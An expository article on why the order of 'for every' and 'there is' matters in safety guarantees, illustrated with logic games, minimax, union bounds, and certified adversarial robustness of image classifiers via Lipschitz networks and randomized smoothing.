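# Quantifier order in AI safety guarantees: "for every case a safeguard" versus "one safeguard for every case"

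## Why the order of "for every" and "there is" matters

Quantifiers are the words in logic that specify how many things a statement covers. Most of mathematics relies on two of them, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). When a statement contains both, its meaning depends on which comes first. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is true if each lock has its own key, but "There is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key.

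Many claims about the safety of AI systems combine "for every" and "there is", and the order of the two changes the meaning. A company may have a separate patch for every known attack on its chatbot and still have no single version of the chatbot that withstands them all. A *for-all-exists claim* has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where y may depend on x. An *exists-for-all claim* has the form "there is a y such that for every x ...", where the same y must work for every x.

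Ordinary English can leave the order unclear. *Predicate Formulas* (2015), a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the example "Every American has a dream". This could mean that all Americans share one dream, such as owning a home, or that each has their own, such as a peaceful retirement. In mathematics, the order has to be exact. Goldbach's conjecture is that for every even number above 2 there are two primes that add up to it. If the quantifiers are swapped, the same two primes must add up to every even number above 2, which is impossible.

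Albert Meyer (2012) moved the example to computer security in *Predicate Logic, I*, a set of slides for the same MIT course. In the for-all-exists version, a user has a defence for each virus, such as Defender against MYDOOM and Norton against ILOVEYOU. In the exists-for-all version, one scanner protects against all viruses. Meyer comments "∀∃ is expensive!" on the first version and "That's what we want!" on the second.

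### Implication and negation

The exists-for-all claim is the stronger one because it implies the other. If a master key opens every lock, then every lock has a key that opens it, namely the master key.

The converse fails. If two locks have different keys, each lock has a key that opens it, but no single key opens both. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a counterexample in the integers. For every integer n there is a larger one, n + 1, but no integer is larger than all integers. Logicians call the mistaken inference a quantifier shift. An example is concluding that one woman is the mother of everyone because everyone has a mother.

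Moving "not" past a quantifier changes "for every" to "there is", and vice versa. Here R(x, y) means "key y opens lock x".

| Claim | In symbols | Negation | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lock has a key | ∀x ∃y R(x, y) | Some lock resists every key | ∃x ∀y not R(x, y) |
| One key opens every lock | ∃y ∀x R(x, y) | Every key fails on some lock | ∀y ∃x not R(x, y) |

So the two claims are refuted in very different ways. "Every attack has a defence" is hard to refute, because a critic needs one attack that beats all possible defences, including those nobody has invented yet. To refute "one defence stops every attack", the critic needs an attack that beats each candidate defence, but can use a different attack for each one and design it after studying that defence. Security researchers call this an *adaptive attack*. If a developer names the particular defence, a single successful attack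 on it refutes the claim.

The order of the quantifiers affects how to interpret a track record. Suppose researchers have broken twenty published defences, each with a tailor-made attack. That is evidence against there being one defence that stops every attack, but hardly any evidence against the claim that every attack has some defence that stops it, because each of the twenty attacks may have a good patch. Similarly, a long list of patched attacks is no evidence that any one system resists them all.

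### Quantifiers as moves in a game

Logicians also read these statements as games, which makes the role of information clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* recounts that C. S. Peirce suggested in the 1890s that "every" and "some" differ in who chooses the object. Leon Henkin and Jaakko Hintikka later built the idea into a theory. Two players, Abelard and Eloise, read the formula from left to right. Abelard chooses a value at each ∀, and Eloise chooses one at each ∃. Eloise wins if the relation at the end holds for the chosen values; otherwise Abelard wins. The sentence is true exactly when Eloise has a winning strategy, a set of rules that wins for her whatever Abelard does. Negating the sentence swaps the players' roles.

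In the game for ∀x ∃y R(x, y), Abelard names a lock and Eloise then looks for a key. In the game for ∃y ∀x R(x, y), Eloise has to put her key on the table first, and Abelard walks off to find a lock it does not fit. Whoever comes second in the formula moves second and may use what the first mover chose. (In AI debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, it matters in the same way whether the honest side may pick its strategy after learning which opponent it faces.)

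Eloise's strategy in the for-all-exists game is a *response function*, a rule f that picks a y for each x so that R(x, f(x)) always holds. Logicians call it a Skolem function. For the integers above, f(n) = n + 1 works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) describes the exists-for-all claim in the same terms, except that the function must be constant, so the same y works for every x.

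Eloise also needs to see Abelard's move. Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu devised independence-friendly logic to express cases where she can't. Their notation (∀x)(∃y/∀x) R(x, y) means that for every x there is a y such that R(x, y), and that y does not depend on x. Eloise still moves after Abelard, but her response function must be constant. She has to choose the same y for every x, so moving second doesn't help her.

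If Abelard picks 0 or 1 and Eloise must match his number without seeing it, neither player has a winning strategy. Eloise has none because each number she could pick loses to one of his two choices. Abelard has none because she might pick the same number he does. By contrast, one player always has a winning strategy in a finite game where both players see all earlier moves.

### One guard, two gates

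The matching game is a simple model of defence. A warehouse has two gates and one night guard, and a burglar will try one of the gates.

| | Burglar at north gate | Burglar at south gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at north gate** | stopped | gets in |
| **Guard at south gate** | gets in | stopped |

For every attack there is a defence, which is to stand at the gate the burglar is about to try, but there is no single defence that stops both attacks. If the guard scores 1 for stopping the burglar and 0 otherwise, a guard who moves second scores 1, and a guard who commits first, in the burglar's view, scores 0. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. *The game semantics of game theory* (2019) describes it as having a second-move advantage, because either player would gain from replying to the other's move.

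Now suppose the guard tosses a coin each evening and goes north with probability q. A burglar meets the guard with probability q at the north gate and 1 − q at the south gate. A burglar who knows q, but not how tonight's coin fell, picks the gate where the guard is less likely to be. The guard therefore maximizes the smaller of q and 1 − q by choosing q = 1/2, for a score of 1/2. No strategy gives the guard a higher score, because a burglar who chooses a gate by tossing a fair coin gets past half the time wherever the guard stands.

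Randomising therefore turns a guaranteed loss into an even chance, and it restores a kind of exists-for-all claim, because there is one lottery over defences that stops each attack with probability one half. This is a much weaker guarantee than "always", and the probability falls as the number of options grows. The matching game on n values has value 1/n, according to *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications* (2014), so with ten gates the guard stops one burglar in ten. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. Even with only two gates, if the burglar can come back every night without penalty, the chance that the guard stops ten visits in a row is 1 in 1,024.

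John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the agreement between the two orders of play holds generally. Let A be the table of payoffs to the defender, p the defender's lottery over rows and q the attacker's lottery over columns. The expected payoff is then pᵀAq, and the *minimax theorem* is the equation

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq).

On the left, the defender announces a lottery first and the attacker replies. On the right, the attacker announces first. The left side never exceeds the right, because committing first never helps. The two sides are guaranteed to be equal when one player's gain is the other's loss, each has finitely many options, both can randomise, and the payoff that counts is the expected one. The player who moves second can know the probabilities but must not know the result of the draw. If the burglar sees the coin land before choosing,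 the game is again the one in the original table.

Later versions of the theorem allow infinitely many options if each player's set of choices is convex and compact (for sets of numbers, convex means free of gaps and compact means closed and bounded). The payoff must also be continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. Without the concavity and convexity conditions, the order of play can matter again. Suppose one player chooses x and the other chooses y, both from 0 to 1, and the player choosing x receives (x − y)². If x is chosen first, the opponent sets y equal to x and the payoff is 0. If y is chosen first, the best choice is 1/2, the opponent then picks 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1/4. The theorem doesn't cover this game because the payoff is convex in x rather than concave.

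### When the weaker claim yields the stronger one

With a coin toss, one fixed defence can cover every case, but not with certainty. In some situations the exists-for-all claim follows from the for-all-exists claim without that loss, and the simplest is when there are finitely many cases. Terence Tao points out in *Compactness and Compactification* that every real-valued function on a finite set has a bound. If each case has its own number, the largest is a bound that holds for every case, called a *uniform bound*.

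Suppose each of five bacteria dies at or above some temperature, which is 75 degrees for the hardiest. Heating to 75 degrees kills all five. This works as a safeguard only if the maximum is also safe. With antibiotics, the dose for the hardiest infection might poison the patient. When defences are not numbers, the equivalent of taking the maximum is using all of them at once, as a caretaker carries a ring of keys. The guard cannot do this because he has only one body. Filters on a chatbot can run side by side, but each may also block some harmless requests, and a thousand of them could block almost everything.

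With infinitely many cases, there may be no largest threshold. If the n-th case has threshold n, for example, every case has a finite threshold, but no finite threshold covers them all. The weak and uniform versions of Goodhart's law, which is about the harm from optimising a flawed goal too hard, differ in whether a single threshold must cover every case.

When there are infinitely many cases, compactness can still guarantee one choice that works for all of them. The standard example is continuity. A function f is continuous if for every point a and every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) lies within ε of f(a) whenever x lies within δ of a. Here δ may depend on a. The function is *uniformly* continuous if, for each ε, the same δ works at every point.

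The function 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is continuous but not uniformly continuous. With tolerance 1, the largest distance that works at the point a is a²/(1 + a). This is about 0.009 at a = 0.1 and about 0.0001 at a = 0.01, and it shrinks toward zero as a does, so no single distance works at every point. On the closed interval from 0.1 to 1, the function is uniformly continuous, and for tolerance 1 a distance of 0.009 works at every point.

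The general theorem, due to Eduard Heine and Georg Cantor, is that a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. The proof turns an infinite problem into a finite one:

1. Fix ε. Around each point a, find a distance δₐ within which f stays within ε/2 of f(a).
2. Draw an interval of radius δₐ/2 around each a. Together these intervals cover the set, and on a compact set finitely many of them already do.
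3. Take δ to be the smallest of those finitely many radii. It is positive because there are finitely many.
4. If x and y lie within δ of each other, x falls in one of the chosen intervals, and y is then within δₐ of that interval's centre. Both f(x) and f(y) are within ε/2 of the value at the centre, so they are within ε of each other.

Tao calls this kind of step, from separate bounds to a single bound, a local-to-global principle. It fails on the open interval (0, 1) and on the whole real line. Even where it works, the resulting δ may be too small to be useful.

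The remaining route is to observe the case before acting. Hintikka's strategy for Eloise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "wait and see", is to let Abelard choose and then play the reply prepared for that choice. In symbols, ∀x ∃y R(x, y) is equivalent to ∃f ∀x R(x, f(x)). A for-all-exists claim about keys is therefore also an exists-for-all claim about key cabinets, because if every lock has a key, one cabinet holding all those keys serves every lock.

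The equivalence establishes that a response function exists but gives no method for computing one, and for infinite collections it relies on the axiom of choice. Using the function also requires telling cases apart, as a locksmith must read the number on a lock to choose the right key. If two locks look identical but need different keys, no rule based on appearance can open both on the first attempt. Within each group of cases that look alike, a defender therefore needs the exists-for-all claim to hold, meaning that one response works for every case in the group. Attackers have a strong incentive to make harmful cases look like harmless ones.

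### Probability as a third quantifier

"With probability at least 1 − δ" also behaves like a quantifier. It means "for all but at most a share δ of the random draws", and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) writes it as ∀ with a superscript δ. Its position among the other quantifiers can therefore change what a statement means.

Compare two guarantees for a system with some randomness in it, say from the way its makers trained it:

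- For each input, the system is correct with probability 0.999.
- With probability 0.999, the system is correct on all inputs.

The probability that a system is correct on each input does not determine the probability that it is correct on all of them. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible inputs, and its makers draw a random number from 1 to 1,000. The system then errs only on the input with that number. It is correct on each input with probability 0.999, but the probability that it is correct on all inputs is zero. An attacker who has to choose an input without knowing the number succeeds one time in a thousand, while an attacker who learns the number succeeds every time. Now suppose instead that one of the 1,000 numbers makes the system err on every input and the others cause no errors. The system is still correct on each input with probability 0.999, but now it is also correct on all inputs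 with probability 0.999.

The *union bound* shows how much per-input reliability is enough. Let X be the number of inputs on which the system fails. The average of X over the random draws is the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are related. Whenever at least one failure occurs, X is at least 1, so the probability of any failure cannot exceed the average of X. Hence

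P(at least one failure) ≤ P(failure on input 1) + ... + P(failure on input N).

With a failure probability of 0.001 on each of N inputs, this comes to 0.001 × N. The last column of the table gives the result of the reverse calculation, a per-input failure probability small enough for a 0.999 probability of success on all N inputs together.

| Inputs | Union bound on any failure | Exact value if failures are independent | Per-input failure rate that suffices |
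|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 (no information) | 0.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | no information | practically 1 | 1 in 1 billion |

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks, where one wrong step spoils the result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, note that a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps, although 99% accuracy on separate questions would count as solving a benchmark. They had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, in a version with over a million moves. At each step, the system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the votes are independent, each is correct with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the correct answer wins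 with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the formula gives about one error in a million steps, so a million-step run would probably fail. With k = 5, the error rate per step drops to about 1 in 10 billion, and the union bound puts the chance of any error in a million steps at about 1 in 10,000. Meyerson and colleagues completed the task without an error. The calculation requires p to exceed one half. It also requires errors to be independent across votes, which is why the system threw out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting.

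A prompt of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, far more than a million. Multiplying any measurable per-prompt failure rate by that number gives a bound far above 1, which guarantees nothing. With uncountably many cases, the failure probabilities cannot be summed this way. Learning theorists often face this problem because a learner picks a rule *after* seeing the data, while the elementary bounds hold for each rule fixed in advance.

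One remedy in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* is David McAllester's quantifier reversal lemma of 1998. It starts from a bound on each rule separately: for all but a share δ of samples of m examples, if the rule fits the sample perfectly, its true error rate is below roughly ln(1/δ)/m. The lemma puts the sample first, so that for all but a share δ of samples, a looser bound holds for all but a share α of the rules at once. With 10,000 examples, δ and α both at 1%, and the lemma's free parameter at one half, the bound on the error rises from about 0.05% to about 0.2%. The lemma also leaves up to 1% of the rules uncovered, and a learner could still choose one of them.

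*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes on learning theory, presents another substitute for the union bound, the change of measure inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the resulting bounds hold for all weightings of the rules simultaneously, but they include a penalty that grows with the distance between the weighting the learner ends up with and one fixed before the data came in.

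Compressed sensing, the recovery of a long signal from a small number of measurements, has standard names for the two orders. An appendix to *Communication-Efficient Distributed SGD with Compressed Sensing* (2021) describes both. In a "for-each" scheme, an engineer draws a random measurement matrix for each signal, and the guarantee covers any one signal fixed beforehand. In a "for-all" scheme, one matrix serves every signal. The for-each guarantee no longer applies directly if a later signal depends on the result of an earlier reconstruction with the same matrix. This limitation also matters outside signal processing, because an adaptive attacker, who probes a system and builds the next input from its replies, creates the same dependence.

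*L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (2013) shows that a for-all guarantee can require far more measurements than a for-each guarantee. Suppose a signal has N entries, and the reconstruction error may be at most C times the error of the best approximation with k nonzero entries, with both errors measured as Euclidean distance. A single matrix for all signals then needs at least N/C² measurements, which is 250,000 for a million entries and C = 2. A for-each scheme with the same error measure can work with a number that grows roughly as k times the logarithm of N.

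In the proof, Abelard chooses a signal after Eloise, the engineer, has committed to a matrix. Any matrix with m < N rows maps some nonzero signals to zero, and no decoder can tell them apart from the zero signal. If m is much smaller than N, at least one of them has nearly all its weight on a single entry, so it is the kind of simple signal that the scheme was supposed to recover.

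## Robustness certificates for classifiers

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list. A company that releases one is in the same position as the engineer who had to commit to one measurement matrix, because anyone who obtains the classifier can then search for images on which it fails. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's label changes. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery of adversarial examples to two research groups working independently in the early 2010s. They add that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary testing misses them.

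Researchers have proposed many defences that withstood the attacks known at the time and failed against better ones. A *robustness certificate* is meant to end that cycle. It is a proof that a classifier's answer on an input stays the same under every change up to a stated size. If F(x) is the label of input x, a certificate at x with radius r(x) is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r(x), F(x′) = F(x).

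The double bars here mean the Euclidean distance between two images, each treated as a list of pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 can turn one black pixel white or shift each of 100 pixels by 0.1.

The label F(x) can be wrong even when it is certified. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees only that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy* at a fixed radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate of at least that radius.

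### A radius for every input, but not one for all

The classifier sign(x) labels each nonzero number as positive or negative. Changing x by less than |x| does not change its sign, so the radius is r(x) = |x| if it covers only changes strictly smaller than r(x). The input 3 has radius 3, and the input 0.01 has radius 0.01. Every input except the boundary point 0 has a positive radius, which is a for-all-exists claim.

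The exists-for-all claim, that one positive radius works for every input, is false. For any positive radius r, the inputs r/4 and −r/4 are only r/2 apart but have different labels. The radii shrink toward zero near the boundary, as the distances for 1/x did near zero. If all inputs were at least 0.1 from the boundary, the radius 0.1 would work for all of them.

Better training cannot remove the problem, because it affects every classifier that uses at least two labels on the space of all possible images. If a picture the classifier labels "cat" is morphed into one it labels "dog" in steps shorter than r, the label has to change at some step, and the images before and after that step are less than r apart.

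Finding r(x) for a neural network is much harder than for sign(x). Checking exactly whether a given radius holds is NP-complete for common networks and impractical for large ones. A faster method bounds how steeply the network's scores can change. Suppose a two-class network computes a score f(x) and picks the label by its sign. The score is *L-Lipschitz* if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. To change the label, an attacker must move the score from f(x) to zero, which requires changing the input by at least |f(x)|/L, so |f(x)|/L is a certified radius. With more than two classes, the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 · L), so scores of 3.0 and 2.6 with L = 1 give a radius of about 0.28.

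The constant L is a uniform bound, but the radius it yields depends on the input. For sign(x) with score x, L is 1 and the formula gives a radius of exactly |x|. When L is large, even a large gap between the top scores guarantees only a small radius. Brau and colleagues show an image for which a standard network's gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

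### Abstaining near the boundary

A uniform claim becomes possible again if the classifier is allowed to give no answer. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an output ⊥, meaning "no certified answer". For a single fixed ε, they call a classifier *ε-globally robust* if, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, the two labels agree or at least one of them is ⊥.

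The network computes a score for ⊥, as it does for each class. To each losing class's score, it adds the most that an input change of size ε could close the gap to the winner. If any of these sums exceeds the winner's score, the network outputs ⊥. Suppose the top two scores are again 3.0 and 2.6, and each can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For ε = 0.1, the runner-up could gain 0.1 and the winner could lose 0.1, which would close only 0.2 of the 0.4 gap, so the network answers. For ε = 0.3, the combined change could be 0.6, so the network abstains.

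With a required radius of 0.1, the rule applied to sign(x) classifies an input only when |x| exceeds 0.1. Any input classified as positive is therefore more than 0.2 away from any input classified as negative, so the classifier is 0.2-globally robust.

The drawback is that the classifier leaves some inputs unanswered. A classifier that always abstains is globally robust for every ε, so the guarantee needs an accuracy figure beside it. Leino and colleagues reached 63% certified accuracy at radius 1.58 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The network abstained or was wrong on the other 37% of images.

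An attacker can also make the classifier stop answering. In the example above, moving the input from 0.15 to 0.05 changes the output from "positive" to ⊥, which the definition allows. This may be acceptable for a photo archive, where a person can look at the picture, but in a car's vision system it is a hazard.

Leino and colleagues prove that using a single L for the whole input space need not, in principle, reduce accuracy, even though a network can be steep in places where no real image lies. If one network certifies a finite set of points with a separate slope bound around each point, there is another network that gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with one global bound. The proof constructs the second network from the points themselves, and nothing guarantees that training will find one like it.

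Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code for this method while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that distance. A more general risk is that a common method for computing L approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. Because all the certificates depend on the same L, an error in it can invalidate all of them.

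### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable certificate needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and build a new classifier g from it:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the same for all inputs.
2. Given an image x, make many copies and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every copy.
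3. Run f on the noisy copies. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often.
4. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every image within distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p) of x.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, if 90% of an image's noisy copies get the same label, the radius is 0.64, and at 99% it is 1.16. If the probability p₂ of the runner-up label is also available, the formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

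The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies of x shift by δ too. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability p before the shift, the one whose probability falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.4 lowers the vote to 68% at worst, and the shift must reach 0.64 to lower it to half.

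Smoothing leaves sign(x) unchanged. A noisy copy of x keeps its sign with probability Φ(|x|/σ), so the formula gives σ · |x|/σ = |x|, the exact radius. For other classifiers, the formula can give a radius far below the exact one. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier for which g gives the same label everywhere but the certified radius at some input is arbitrarily small, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists.

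Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. They set the permitted error at α = 0.001, so *for each input* taken separately, the sampled noise has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large.

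ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 50,000 images in its full validation set. If all of them were certified at this level, up to 50 certificates would be false on average, and there would be no way to tell which ones. The experimenters certified a sample of 500 images, for which the probability of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39%.

A joint guarantee requires a smaller α. By the union bound, 99.9% confidence in all 50,000 certificates at once requires α = 0.001/50,000, or 2 in 100 million. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, as the table shows for three possible votes at σ = 0.5.

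| Votes for the winner out of 100,000 | Radius with 99.9% confidence per image | Radius with 99.9% confidence in all 50,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0.632 | 0.626 |
| 99,000 | 1.145 | 1.131 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.786 |

A joint guarantee can cover even a stream of images with no fixed end. If the system allots the k-th image an error of 0.001 · 6/(π²k²), the errors sum to 0.001 over the whole stream, and the millionth image could still get a radius of up to 3.4σ. The system must draw fresh noise after each image arrives. If it reused the same noise to save time, an attacker who learned the noise could look for images on which those draws give misleading results.

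A claim about average accuracy does not require every certificate to be correct. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the share of apparently certified images into a lower bound on the true share. If 49% of 500 images appear certified and α = 0.001, the true share is at least 48% with 99.9% confidence. This bounds the number of false certificates in the sample but does not guarantee that the certificate for any particular image is correct.

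The 49% is their ImageNet result at radius 0.5, for a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. More noise gives larger radii and lower accuracy. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 33% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Prediction is much faster because a vote of 100 copies is often enough, but here too an attacker can make the program abstain, by choosing a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to even.

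### One change for each image, or one for all images

Attackers can also choose either quantifier order. The usual attack computes a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single small change v that fools a classifier on most images. They required that v have size at most ξ and that adding it to a randomly drawn natural image change the classifier's label with probability at least 1 − δ.

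Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current v already fools the classifier on an image, it moves on. If not, it adds to v the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary, then shrinks v back to the permitted size. It repeats this until v fools the classifier on enough of the set.

The algorithm used 10,000 training images and could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, on images whose brightest pixels average about 250. The resulting changes altered the label of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network, although the algorithm had used none of those images. A change computed for one network, VGG-19, also fooled each of five others on at least 53% of images. An attacker could thus prepare the change once, without having seen the target image or, for over half of the images, the target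 network.

For attackers, too, the exists-for-all claim is the stronger one. If it fails, the defender therefore learns less:

| Attack | Claim | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input | For at least 80% of images there is a small change that fools the classifier | More than 20% of images withstand every small change |
| Universal | There is a small change that fools the classifier on at least 80% of images | Each small change fails on more than 20% of images, but perhaps on different images each time |

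Suppose half of all inputs to the classifier sign(x) are +1 and half are −1, and an attacker may shift an input by up to 1.5. A shift of −1.5 changes the classification of +1, and a shift of +1.5 changes that of −1, so the attacker can fool the classifier on every input. But no single shift works on both, so a universal perturbation fools the classifier on at most half of the inputs. The classifier therefore achieves the best possible result here against universal attacks but has no protection against an attacker who sees the input first.

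The guarantee a system needs depends on what the attacker can see before acting. A sticker on a camera lens has to work on whatever passes in front of the camera, so robustness to universal perturbations may be enough. Someone uploading a picture to a content filter can tailor the change to that picture, so the defender needs per-input certificates.

Per-input certificates also cover universal attacks. If 40% of images have certificates of radius 0.5, no single change of that size can fool the classifier on more than the other 60%. That bound can be too pessimistic because it allows for a different change to each image. In the example with +1 and −1, certificates computed separately cover neither input at size 1.5, while an analysis that applies the same shift to both can prove that at least one keeps its label. Zeng and colleagues developed a method for certifying classifiers against universal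 perturbations, and *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) presents a training method that makes networks easier to certify against them.

Training on known universal perturbations is much weaker protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues precomputed ten of them for the VGG-F network and trained it further on images that included them. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, and it still fooled the network on 76% of images, compared with 94% before the extra training.

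### Whether robust classifiers exist and whether anyone can find them

"Robust classifiers are possible" can mean at least three things: that some network can be certified, that a robust classifier exists for a given task, or that an efficient algorithm finds one from examples.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev study interval bound propagation, a simple way to certify a network. The method takes a box of possible inputs and computes lower and upper limits for the output of each layer in turn. The limits can be loose. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the method gives limits of −1 and 1 because it treats the two terms as unrelated. Encouragingly, Baader and colleagues prove that for every continuous function on a compact domain and every tolerance, there is a network that approximates the function and for which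 the computed limits are nearly exact. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem from one common type of network unit to a broad family.

In this theorem, the network depends on the function, but the same network must work for every box of inputs. Certifiable networks therefore exist, but the theorem assumes that the function has already been specified, and nobody can write down the function that separates cat pictures from dog pictures.

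Whether a robust classifier exists for a task depends first on the data. Leino and colleagues show that if F has a certified radius of ε at each of two points and labels them differently, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Conversely, if differently labelled points in a finite set are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest neighbour in the set has a radius of ε at every point in the set. A limit on computing time can also rule out a robust classifier. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs tasks that have efficient classifiers and robust classifiers but no classifier that is both.

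Finding a robust classifier can be computationally infeasible even when one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, first prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though the computation may take exponential time. They then construct a task that has a robust classifier, but for which an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate but fragile classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary. No efficient algorithm in the *statistical query model*, which covers methods that learn from estimated averages over the data rather than from individual examples, can learn a robust classifier for this task.

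That left open whether an algorithm outside the model could succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) largely answered this question with another task, which no efficient algorithm can learn robustly under a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in that task tolerates changes about as large as the examples. Both tasks refute the claim that efficient robust learning is possible whenever a robust classifier exists. Because they are artificial, they don't establish how hard it is to learn to recognise photographs robustly.

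Learnability is an exists-for-all claim, because it requires one algorithm that, for every allowed data distribution, probably finds a good classifier from a stated number of examples. In ordinary learning, picking the classifier that best fits the examples is enough for any family of classifiers with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

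Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that this recipe can fail when the classifier must also be robust. For some families, even some with VC dimension 1, no algorithm that outputs a member of the family learns robustly. But for every family with finite VC dimension, some algorithm succeeds if it may output a classifier outside the family, such as a majority vote over several members.

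*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gives a much simpler algorithm for the case where some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. The algorithm draws many random resamples of the training data, fits a robust classifier to each, and takes a majority vote. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the earlier bound grew exponentially.

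The proof depends on the order of "for the worst change" and "on average over training samples". A single trained classifier can have a weak spot near almost every input, so if the attacker sees the classifier before choosing the change, the error may stay high however much data there is. If the change is chosen before the classifier is trained, only a small share of the possible trained classifiers fail on it. Suppose there are 1,000 trained classifiers and 1,000 possible changes to a certain image, and classifier k errs only on change k. Each change then produces only one wrong vote, so the majority vote is right under every change, even if the attacker knows all the classifiers.

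The number of votes can be large. Montasser proves that some families of VC dimension 10 require 2,047 rounds of robust fitting, however much data is available. The procedure is efficient only if each round is, and there may be no efficient way to do the fitting for tasks like those built from cryptography. Adversarial training, the usual practical substitute, fits the network to the worst changes a search finds, but the search may miss worse ones.

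### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Certificates now cover much larger networks than they did in 2019, but they still apply only to small input changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for changes measured by Euclidean distance. According to the paper, the 2019 smoothing formula still gives the strongest known radius.

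In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, their best network for small changes had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14, and classified 57% of unaltered images correctly. The best earlier certified accuracy at that radius was 40.7%, from a smaller network trained with additional artificial images. Another network, trained for radius 1, reached 22.4% at that radius, while the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, certified accuracy at radius 0.14 reached 81.7%.

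The smoothed classifiers of 2019 already had 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, but each certificate had a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that this chance makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated, since by the formula for a unanimous vote, cutting the permitted error from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 100 million at the same radius takes about 2.6 times as many samples. A stronger objection is that smoothing already requires thousands of runs of the network for each image, while a Lipschitz certificate needs one.

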